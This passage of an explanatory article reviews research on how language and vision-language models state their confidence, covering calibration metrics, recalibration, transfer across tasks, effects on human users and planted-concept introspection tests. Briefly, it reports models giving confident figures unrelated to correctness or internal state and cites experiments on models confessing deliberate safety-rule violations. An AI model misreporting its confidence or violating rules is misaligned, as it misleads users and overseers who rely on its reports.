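| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

The untrained model's confidence depended most on the reasoning and least on the answer. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the visual description made almost no difference to confidence in 64% to 73% of cases.

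Some of this stability is reasonable. Yang and colleagues had another model write the new descriptions, with instructions to stay consistent with the image and keep the same final answer. A second accurate description of a picture, or a different sound argument for the same answer, is no reason to become more or less confident. The answer swaps are better evidence of a problem, because two different answers to a mathematics problem usually can't both be right. But if both are wrong, they may deserve the same low confidence.

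### Hiding the reasoning, and second thoughts

In another test, Yang and colleagues let the model write its response, then hid a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its description and reasoning, but not its answer, before it gave its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid more of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it.

They conclude that the model makes little use of its reasoning when it states its confidence. The rise may have another explanation. Hiding words at random garbles the text, which might itself lower confidence. When the whole text is hidden, the model can still judge the answer directly from the image and the question.

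They also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses. They cut the response off just before each phrase, and again after the sentence that followed, and measured confidence in the same final answer both times. In 78.5% of cases, confidence changed by no more than 2 points, and it did not tend to fall overall. In one response with six such phrases, the model got the answer wrong and gave a confidence of 9 out of 10.

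A hesitation should lower confidence only if it makes an error more likely, and "let me recheck" may come before a successful check. Still, the result differs from that of Yoon and colleagues, who found that deleting hedges and second thoughts from a text model's reasoning made the model more overconfident. The effect of written doubts on the stated figure therefore seems to depend on the model or the task.

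### One confidence for seeing, another for reasoning

A single figure can't show whether a model is unsure of what is in the picture or of what follows from it. The method in *VL-Calibration*, from April 2026, therefore trains models to give two scores from 0 to 10, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning).

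If visual confidence is 0.2 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, their harmonic mean gives an overall confidence of 0.36 / 1.1, or about 0.33. An ordinary average would give 0.55, which is high for an answer based on something the model has probably misread. The harmonic mean isn't the probability that both steps are right, which would be 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, if the steps were independent.

The training rewards right answers and penalises the squared error of the overall confidence, as the Brier score does. Visual confidence needs its own target, but there are no labels showing which descriptions are accurate, so the researchers used a substitute. A description scores highly if hiding 80% of the image greatly changes the model's word probabilities and if those probabilities are concentrated on a few words.

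Across 13 sets of visual questions, training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. For the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.764. (The paper's text gives the 8B model's starting ECE as 0.204, but its table gives 0.401.)

Part of the fall in ECE comes from better answers. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. That gain alone would have cut its ECE by 0.21, about two thirds of the total reduction, if the model had been overconfident throughout and its mean confidence had stayed the same. Splitting the confidence in two did little by itself. The same kind of training gave an ECE of 0.167 with one confidence figure and 0.164 with two, and most of the further improvement came after the researchers added the target for visual confidence.

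They then examined 1,000 responses by hand to see which wrong answers the model still gave confidently. Among wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was visual hallucination, where the model described something absent from the image or misread what was there. Others came from flawed logic, or from relying on what is usually true instead of on the image. Right answers with low confidence mostly involved unclear visual details. This doesn't show that the model is more overconfident in its perception than in its reasoning, because visual mistakes may be the most common kind overall.

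### Does the training teach a model to check its answers?

Yang and colleagues object that this training lowers ECE but makes confidence depend less on the response. They point out that the share of visual swaps that make almost no difference to confidence rises from about 40% to between 82% and 90%. They suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty.

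Their swap test probably exaggerates the effect of training. The untrained model gives a single confidence, but the trained model gives separate visual and reasoning confidences, and they averaged the changes in the two. A new visual description should affect visual confidence but need not affect reasoning confidence. If the divergence is 0.18 for visual confidence and zero for reasoning confidence, the average is 0.09, which counts as almost no change. They also report that two other training methods, which keep a single confidence, made that confidence somewhat more responsive to swaps. In the 8B model, the share of visual swaps that made almost no difference rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

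Two measures that don't average the changes in this way provide better evidence. The first is how much confidence falls when the researchers hide the model's own description and reasoning. The second is how much it falls when they add a single error to a good response written by a larger model. The error is a false detail in the description, a slip in the reasoning or a wrong answer.

| Model | Fall when its own reasoning is hidden (points) | Fall when one error is added (points) |
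|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | −1.8 | 6.5 |

After training, hiding the reasoning no longer lowered confidence. Confidence rose slightly instead, by an amount within the margin of error for the 4B model and just outside it for the 8B model. Yang and colleagues use the term "trajectory grounding" for the degree to which confidence depends on the particular response that led to the answer.

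The falls in the last column are small but positive for every question set, so the models do respond to errors in the right direction. A larger fall wouldn't always be better, because when the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still right, and a model able to verify that answer should remain confident in it. This doesn't apply to the trained model's visual confidence, which should fall when the description is false. The errors were also hard to spot. When another model compared the good and bad versions, it identified the bad one in only 72% to 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

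The responses were least sensitive to errors in the visual description. These models' confidence often stays the same when their account of what they saw is wrong, which is different from human underconfidence about perception.

*VL-Calibration* appeared before this objection, but two of its tests are relevant to it. In one, the researchers removed the images from a set of mathematics problems, and mean confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218 for the trained model and from 0.926 to 0.698 for the untrained model. The trained model's confidence therefore depends on having an image, but a model can detect a missing image without checking its own description or reasoning.

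In the other test, people labelled whether the model had read each image correctly. The trained model's visual confidence was much lower for images it had misread than for those it had read correctly, while the untrained model's was high for both. This is better evidence that the figure depends on whether the model read the image correctly, but a model that recognised which images were hard to read could produce the same result without checking its own description.

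The training's benefits also didn't carry over well to other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the models on parts of two broader sets of visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA. The 4B model's ECE rose from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. The 8B model's ECE fell on both, but neither model's AUROC changed by more than about 0.01. If training had taught the models a general way to check their answers, their AUROC should have improved here too.

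### One question, two incompatible answers

The confidence a text model states can be just as insensitive to the answer. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model gave 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because someone has presented it.

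Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this on a larger scale with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each question with up to 30 different answers and measured how much the model's confidence changed between answers. The questions tested recall (TriviaQA), academic knowledge (MMLU) and logical reasoning (LogiQA). On all three, most changes were close to zero. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the untrained models they tested still gave mostly high confidence.

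The answers in each pair were chosen to be different, without regard to which were right, so many pairs may have contained two wrong answers. But the models' AUROC supports the conclusion. Before any training, Gemma's AUROC was 0.53 on TriviaQA, 0.50 on MMLU and 0.51 on LogiQA, so its confidence was almost useless for finding errors in its own answers.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models, using only trivia questions, to give high confidence to a right answer and low confidence to a wrong answer to the same question.

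| Task | Gemma 2 9B, ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall) | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| MMLU (knowledge and some reasoning) | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| LogiQA (reasoning) | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.578 |

Accuracy changed by less than a point on average, so better answers don't explain these gains. After training, Gemma also put more attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words) on the answer when stating its confidence. But AUROC improved much less on reasoning than on recall. Training on trivia made the model's percentages for logic questions more accurate on average, but only slightly better at separating its correct conclusions from its wrong ones.

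### How a text model forms the number

Experiments on the internals of a larger model show that information about the answer can influence the stated figure. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions without written reasoning. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or works it out as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later.

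The researchers focused on the line break immediately after the answer, before the model has to state its confidence. When they copied the model's internal activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swapping activity between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, so the change didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

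They then blocked particular connections. Blocking the model's access to the question and answer when it wrote its confidence had no more effect than a control. Blocking its access to the line break changed the figure in about 21% of cases. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had a similar effect, but at an earlier stage of processing. Information therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the stated figure. The effects were partial, which suggests there are other routes as well.

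The stated figure reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

This seems to conflict with the results of Seo and colleagues, especially since disrupting the answer made Gemma 3's confidence fall to the lowest level on questions where it had been high. Part of the explanation may be that the models differ in how informative their confidence is. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, well above that of the smaller Gemma 2. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues found the same route from answer to confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. This route may exist in a model but have little effect on the confidence it states.

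The route also appeared on mathematics questions and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect, because information about confidence was spread through the written reasoning. This is some evidence that a reasoning model's confidence can draw on its chain of thought, although Magistral was answering trivia questions.

### Likely to be right, or ready to commit?

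Confidence can depend on the answer without being a good guide to whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Internal confidence predicted both about equally well.

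A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer for which its stated confidence is below 70%, that confidence will predict its choices perfectly, however poorly it predicts errors. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that internal confidence could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, what remained still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (median 0.49).

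The comparison is less clear for reasoning models. In four of seven cases, stated confidence was better than internal confidence at identifying the models' right answers. The probability a model assigns to its final answer is a poor measure of internal confidence in these models, because much of their uncertainty shows up earlier, in the reasoning.

Gemma 4 31B provides the most direct evidence that something specific to the answer is involved. On multiple-choice recall questions, Kumaran used the model's internal activity to predict whether it would later withhold its answer. The AUROC was 0.68 for activity at the end of the question and 0.94 for activity just after the answer. Activity after the answer predicted whether the answer was right much less well, with an AUROC of 0.66. Some of the increase from 0.68 to 0.94 may come from further processing of the question, but the increase is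 too large to be easily explained by the type of question alone.

A model's stated confidence can contain information about its answer, much of it about whether the model would commit to that answer. The evidence for this comes mostly from recall tasks in text models. The evidence that stated confidence doesn't depend on the answer comes mostly from visual mathematics and from smaller models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the task.

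The stated figure also omits some useful information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity identified right answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was near chance. In other cases the figure adds information. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combined Claude's stated confidence with a score based on its reasoning. This raised AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, where Claude gave similar figures each time it was asked, but by only 0.006 on the harder GPQA, where its figures varied much more.

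### The scale changes the number

The figure also depends on which numbers a model tends to write. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggested that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Dai and Wang tested whether newer models adapt to different scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the figures from the six main models were well outside the permitted range.

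A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. The researchers measured this with a score based on meta-d′, which corrects for how well the model does the task. A score of 1 means that confidence reflected all the available information. Changing from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The exact values need some caution, because the study reports that GPT-5.2 got only 78% of school arithmetic problems right, which is implausibly low and may mean that some right answers were marked wrong.

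When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models kept giving figures near the top and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69. A scale like this can also reverse the apparent direction of a model's error. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and always writes 90. On a 0–100 scale, it is 10 points overconfident. On a 60–100 scale, 90 is three quarters of the way up and means 75%, so the same model is 5 points underconfident.

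Larger models seem to be less affected by how researchers ask for confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts that used different scales, or asked for "certainty" instead of "confidence", and found that larger models' figures agreed more closely across prompts.

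## How far can a model's report of its own confidence be trusted from one task to another?

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and its staff have time to check only some of the answers. They accept any answer for which the model gives a confidence of 90% or more, and check the rest. When they test this rule on a recall task, 90% of the accepted answers are right.

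The staff then use the rule on a reasoning task, where only 60% of the accepted answers are right. They get no warning, because the model's confidence figures look the same as before.

### What recalibration can repair

The usual remedy is to recalibrate by marking a sample of answers from the new task, working out how often answers at each stated confidence level are correct, and using that rate in place of the model's stated confidence. About 370 marked answers are enough to estimate a rate of 60% to within 5 points either way.

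How much recalibration helps depends on whether the model's confidence varies from answer to answer. Suppose the model gave 99% confidence on 300 of the 1,000 reasoning answers, of which 95% were right, and 90% confidence on the other 700, of which 45% were right. The total is still 600 right answers. After recalibration, the rule accepts only the first 300. If the model had given 90% on all 1,000 answers, recalibration would change every figure to 60%, and the rule would accept none of them.

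| 1,000 reasoning answers | Accepted | Errors let through | Sent for checking | Right answers among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| After, if the figures were 99% and 90% | 300 | 15 | 700 | 315 |
| After, if every figure was 90% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |

In the last case, the new confidence figure is accurate, but the staff must either check every answer or let 400 errors through. Answers that had the same figure before recalibration still share one afterward, so recalibration can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

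*CALIBER* includes a real example of a nearly constant confidence figure. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using several methods to teach it to state its confidence, and then tested it on other questions. One method, which asks for the confidence before the model reasons, gave these results.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Constant confidence that would fit (%) |
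|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | Mathematics | 82.8 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Recall | 62.1 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 80.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 61.4 | 0.190 | 0.571 | 80.4 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 4.9 | 0.756 | 0.487 | 80.5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the model was slightly underconfident on mathematics and overconfident on everything else. All four results then fit a model that states about 80% confidence whatever the question. Such a model would look almost perfectly calibrated on mathematics, but its stated confidence would be about 76 points too high on obscure facts.

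A single correction for all recall tasks may also be too broad. *BaseCal* (2026) tested temperature scaling, the method Kumaran and colleagues used, which corrects confidence with a fitted constant. It carried over poorly between question sets on which the model's accuracy differed, such as TriviaQA and NQ, although both test recall.

A model's average confidence error on one task can hide errors in opposite directions. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave GPT-4.1-nano invented case descriptions and asked whether each patient more likely had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment from depression. On the cases with a definite answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time and 78.4% confident, so it was 15 points underconfident. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs, it was right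 on only 4 of 9 trials and 73% confident. Adding 15 points to every confidence rating would correct the average but leave the model 43 points overconfident on the conflicting cases. That last figure is based on only nine trials, drawn from three case descriptions.

### When calibration matters and when discrimination does

Calibration matters when someone uses a model's reported confidence as a probability. If checking an answer costs £1 and an uncaught error costs £10, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%, or equivalently when confidence is below 90%. If the reported confidence is 30 points too high, staff will skip many checks they should have made.

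If the staff have time for exactly 100 checks, they only need to know how the answers rank by confidence, because they will check the 100 with the lowest confidence. Subtracting 30 points from every figure wouldn't change which answers those are. The relevant score is then discrimination, measured on that task.

A rule that accepts or rejects answers by their confidence usually needs confidence that is well calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact losses depend on how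 the simulation spread the confidence figures. But they report that most published AUROC values for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so a well-calibrated model can still lose many right answers under a strict rule.

### What people do with the figure

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's answer and confidence affect people. They generated yes-or-no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, so most answers required some reasoning as well as knowledge. Their five models, all from 2024 or earlier, got between 35% and 73% right, with mean confidence between 86% and 95%. People got 66% right and were 70% confident.

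In a second experiment, people answered questions, saw a model's answers, and could then revise their own answers and confidence. Some also saw the model's stated confidence. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but people's confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when they saw the model's answers alone and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. Adding the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

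The averages conceal a large difference between answers. The table shows the changes compared with people who could revise without seeing a model's answer.

| What people saw | Model's stated confidence | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 80–90% | −3.3 | +13.3 |
| Answer | Above 90% | +10.3 | −0.5 |
| Answer and confidence | 80–90% | −2.8 | +16.0 |
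| Answer and confidence | Above 90% | +12.5 | +4.1 |

People became more accurate only with the help of the model's most confident answers, and the other answers made them much more overconfident. Answers given with 85% confidence were unreliable, even though that figure sounds fairly safe. For GPT-4o, a line fitted by Sun and colleagues puts accuracy at 80% when the model's stated confidence was 100%, but at only about 54% when it was 90%. Recalibrated figures would have shown people this difference, though the experiment didn't test whether they would have acted on it.

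People often see no confidence figure and judge by the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for people's estimates was only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the useful information in the models' internal confidence. The explanations also led people to overestimate the models' accuracy.

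Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. On the multiple-choice questions, people could also choose their own answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the trials in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but people's own answers were no more accurate. People respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, so a misleading expression can do harm.

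### From reports people can check to reports they can't

The threshold example is also relevant to what models say about themselves more generally. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's confidence is one of the few things it reports about itself that other people can check, because they can find out whether the answer was right.
2. The accuracy of these reports changes from one kind of task to another.
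3. Good calibration on one kind of task therefore doesn't justify trusting the figures on another kind that nobody has tested.
4. It justifies even less trust in reports that nobody can check, such as those about a model's internal states.

If nobody can mark a model's answers on a task, nobody knows its accuracy or can use it to correct the model's reported confidence. This is true whether or not models show the human pattern or difficulty explains the changes between tasks.

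The fourth step is less secure, because a confidence figure depends on more than self-knowledge. Suppose a model's internal confidence in an answer is 90%, it states 90%, and such answers are right 60% of the time. It has reported its internal confidence correctly, but that confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Yona and colleagues argue that models could learn to express their uncertainty faithfully even if they can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because matching words to an internal state requires no facts about the outside world.

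Poor calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report on itself. A model can also be well calibrated by giving the same confidence figure every time, without that figure reflecting any internal state, so good calibration is weak evidence that it can. This supports the fourth step if that step is only that calibration gives little reason to trust a model's other self-reports. It doesn't show that those reports are false or less accurate than the confidence figures.

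Researchers can test faithfulness separately by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, and the early results are poor. Zhang and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the two across 30 open models, which suggests that the stated figure often doesn't reflect even the internal confidence that can be measured.

### Is there one signal for every task?

One reply to the argument is that a model's reported confidence varies between tasks but the signal behind it is stable. If so, someone could learn to interpret the signal using questions with known answers, then use it on other tasks. The logit patterns that Kumaran and colleagues found in both contrast and city-size judgments give this reply some support.

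Researchers can test whether signs of confidence carry over between tasks with a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They train the probe on one kind of question and try it on another. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new questions of the same kind, especially in mathematics, but not consistently when moved from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable improvement across factual recall, logic and mathematics. It concluded that the activity it studied doesn't appear to form a universal representation of confidence.

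Confidence estimates transfer much more easily between recall tasks. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), a probe trained on TriviaQA did nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions as probes trained on those sets.

Other evidence suggests that confidence estimates can transfer between tasks. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate "companion" to estimate a model's confidence while the model was learning mathematics, and reports that the companion's estimates also transferred to factual questions. Transfer was less reliable when the model's internal representations had changed more. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested programs that estimate an AI agent's chance of success on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools such as web search. Training on only knowledge tasks or only reasoning tasks gave an expected calibration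 error (ECE) of about 0.26, while training on a diverse mix gave the lowest error of all the methods.

A shared signal may therefore exist but be hard to find from one kind of task. The successes also come from tests with known answers. If a kind of report has no known answers, nobody could tell whether the signal had transferred to it.

### Does training carry over?

Another reply is that models could learn a general habit of accurate self-report. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the most common answer came up, and calculated the accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. They then trained the models to state that accuracy as their confidence. The table shows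 the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Test questions | In the training mix? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (recall) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
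| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from better confidence estimates. On new kinds of question, the model became slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its confidence percentages improved much less than on familiar kinds. On questions about common misconceptions, the percentages got worse.

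Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on this comparison didn't reliably improve the percentages, or vice versa, so training on one form of confidence report probably wouldn't improve reports about quite different internal states. Training on both together gave GPT-4.1-mini broader gains, including on the new subjects, but left Llama worse at the comparison than training on the comparison alone did.

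*CALIBER*'s own method, which trains the confidence a model states both before and after reasoning, gives the best evidence of transfer between reasoning and recall. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone cut its ECE on trivia from 0.298 to 0.111 and raised its AUROC from 0.597 to 0.857. Seo and colleagues got a much smaller gain in AUROC when they tested transfer from trivia to logic, though with different models. But on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where the *CALIBER* model got about 5% right, its ECE was still 0.399, so it must have been overconfident by at least 30 points.

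Honesty about other things may not transfer to errors of fact. Yona and colleagues cite experiments in which training taught models to "confess" to deliberate violations of safety rules but failed to teach them to admit that they had made up facts. They take this to mean that a model can't learn to report an error that it has no internal sign of.

### People's reports vary too

People's confidence also changes with the task, but others still rely on their self-reports. Steyvers and Peters describe human self-assessment as partly shared across perception, memory and thinking, and partly specific to each. They add that nobody has yet comprehensively tested how general self-assessment is in language models.

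There is good reason not to ignore a model's confidence altogether, but we don't usually trust people's reports equally on every subject. If a surgeon has predicted complications accurately, that is a reason to believe her next prediction about surgery, but much less of a reason to believe one about the stock market. Treating models the same way would mean keeping a separate record of how reliable their confidence is on each kind of task.

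A model's record may also go out of date faster than a person's. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback can improve people's calibration, but there is no evidence that it improves their discrimination. Training can change both in a model, so results for one version may not hold for the next. People at least lowered their estimates slightly after the sketching game, while GPT-4 and Gemini raised theirs.

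When people report something we can't check directly, such as how much something hurts, we believe them partly because they are built like us and their behavior fits what they say. A language model learned from human writing how people describe their feelings, so it could produce a similar description without having a similar state. The human comparison is therefore weakest for the reports in the fourth step.

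### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can check some of a model's reports about its internal states by creating those states themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Conversation alone can't show whether a report is genuine, because a made-up one may read exactly the same.

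Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported a planted concept on about 20% of trials, according to *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Macar, summarising later experiments on open models, reports modest detection rates and no false alarms. Base models lacked the ability, which appeared during later training.

With rates like these, a "yes" is far more reliable than a "no". If researchers plant a concept on half the trials, and the model reports it on 20% of those trials and never raises a false alarm, every "yes" is right, but after a "no" there is a 44% chance that they planted one.

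Detecting a change is also easier than describing it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably say what it was, and sometimes made up a concept instead.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in setting four conditions for counting a report as introspective. The report must describe the model's internal state correctly, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model isn't just inferring its state from its own earlier text. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from translating the state directly into words. A model that writes 90% whatever its internal confidence fails the second condition,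 even if 90% of its answers are correct.

The study found evidence for all four, but the last is hard to establish. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The models' responses still carried information about which concept had been planted. The experiment couldn't rule out that a trace of the concept remained and later processing used it to answer, without the model representing anything about its own state.

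Lindsey warns that planting concepts puts a model in an unnatural situation, and that it isn't clear how the results apply to ordinary use. The third step of the argument applies here too. Success with planted concepts shows accuracy on one kind of report, and it is only limited evidence for what a model says about a preference or a feeling that nobody planted.
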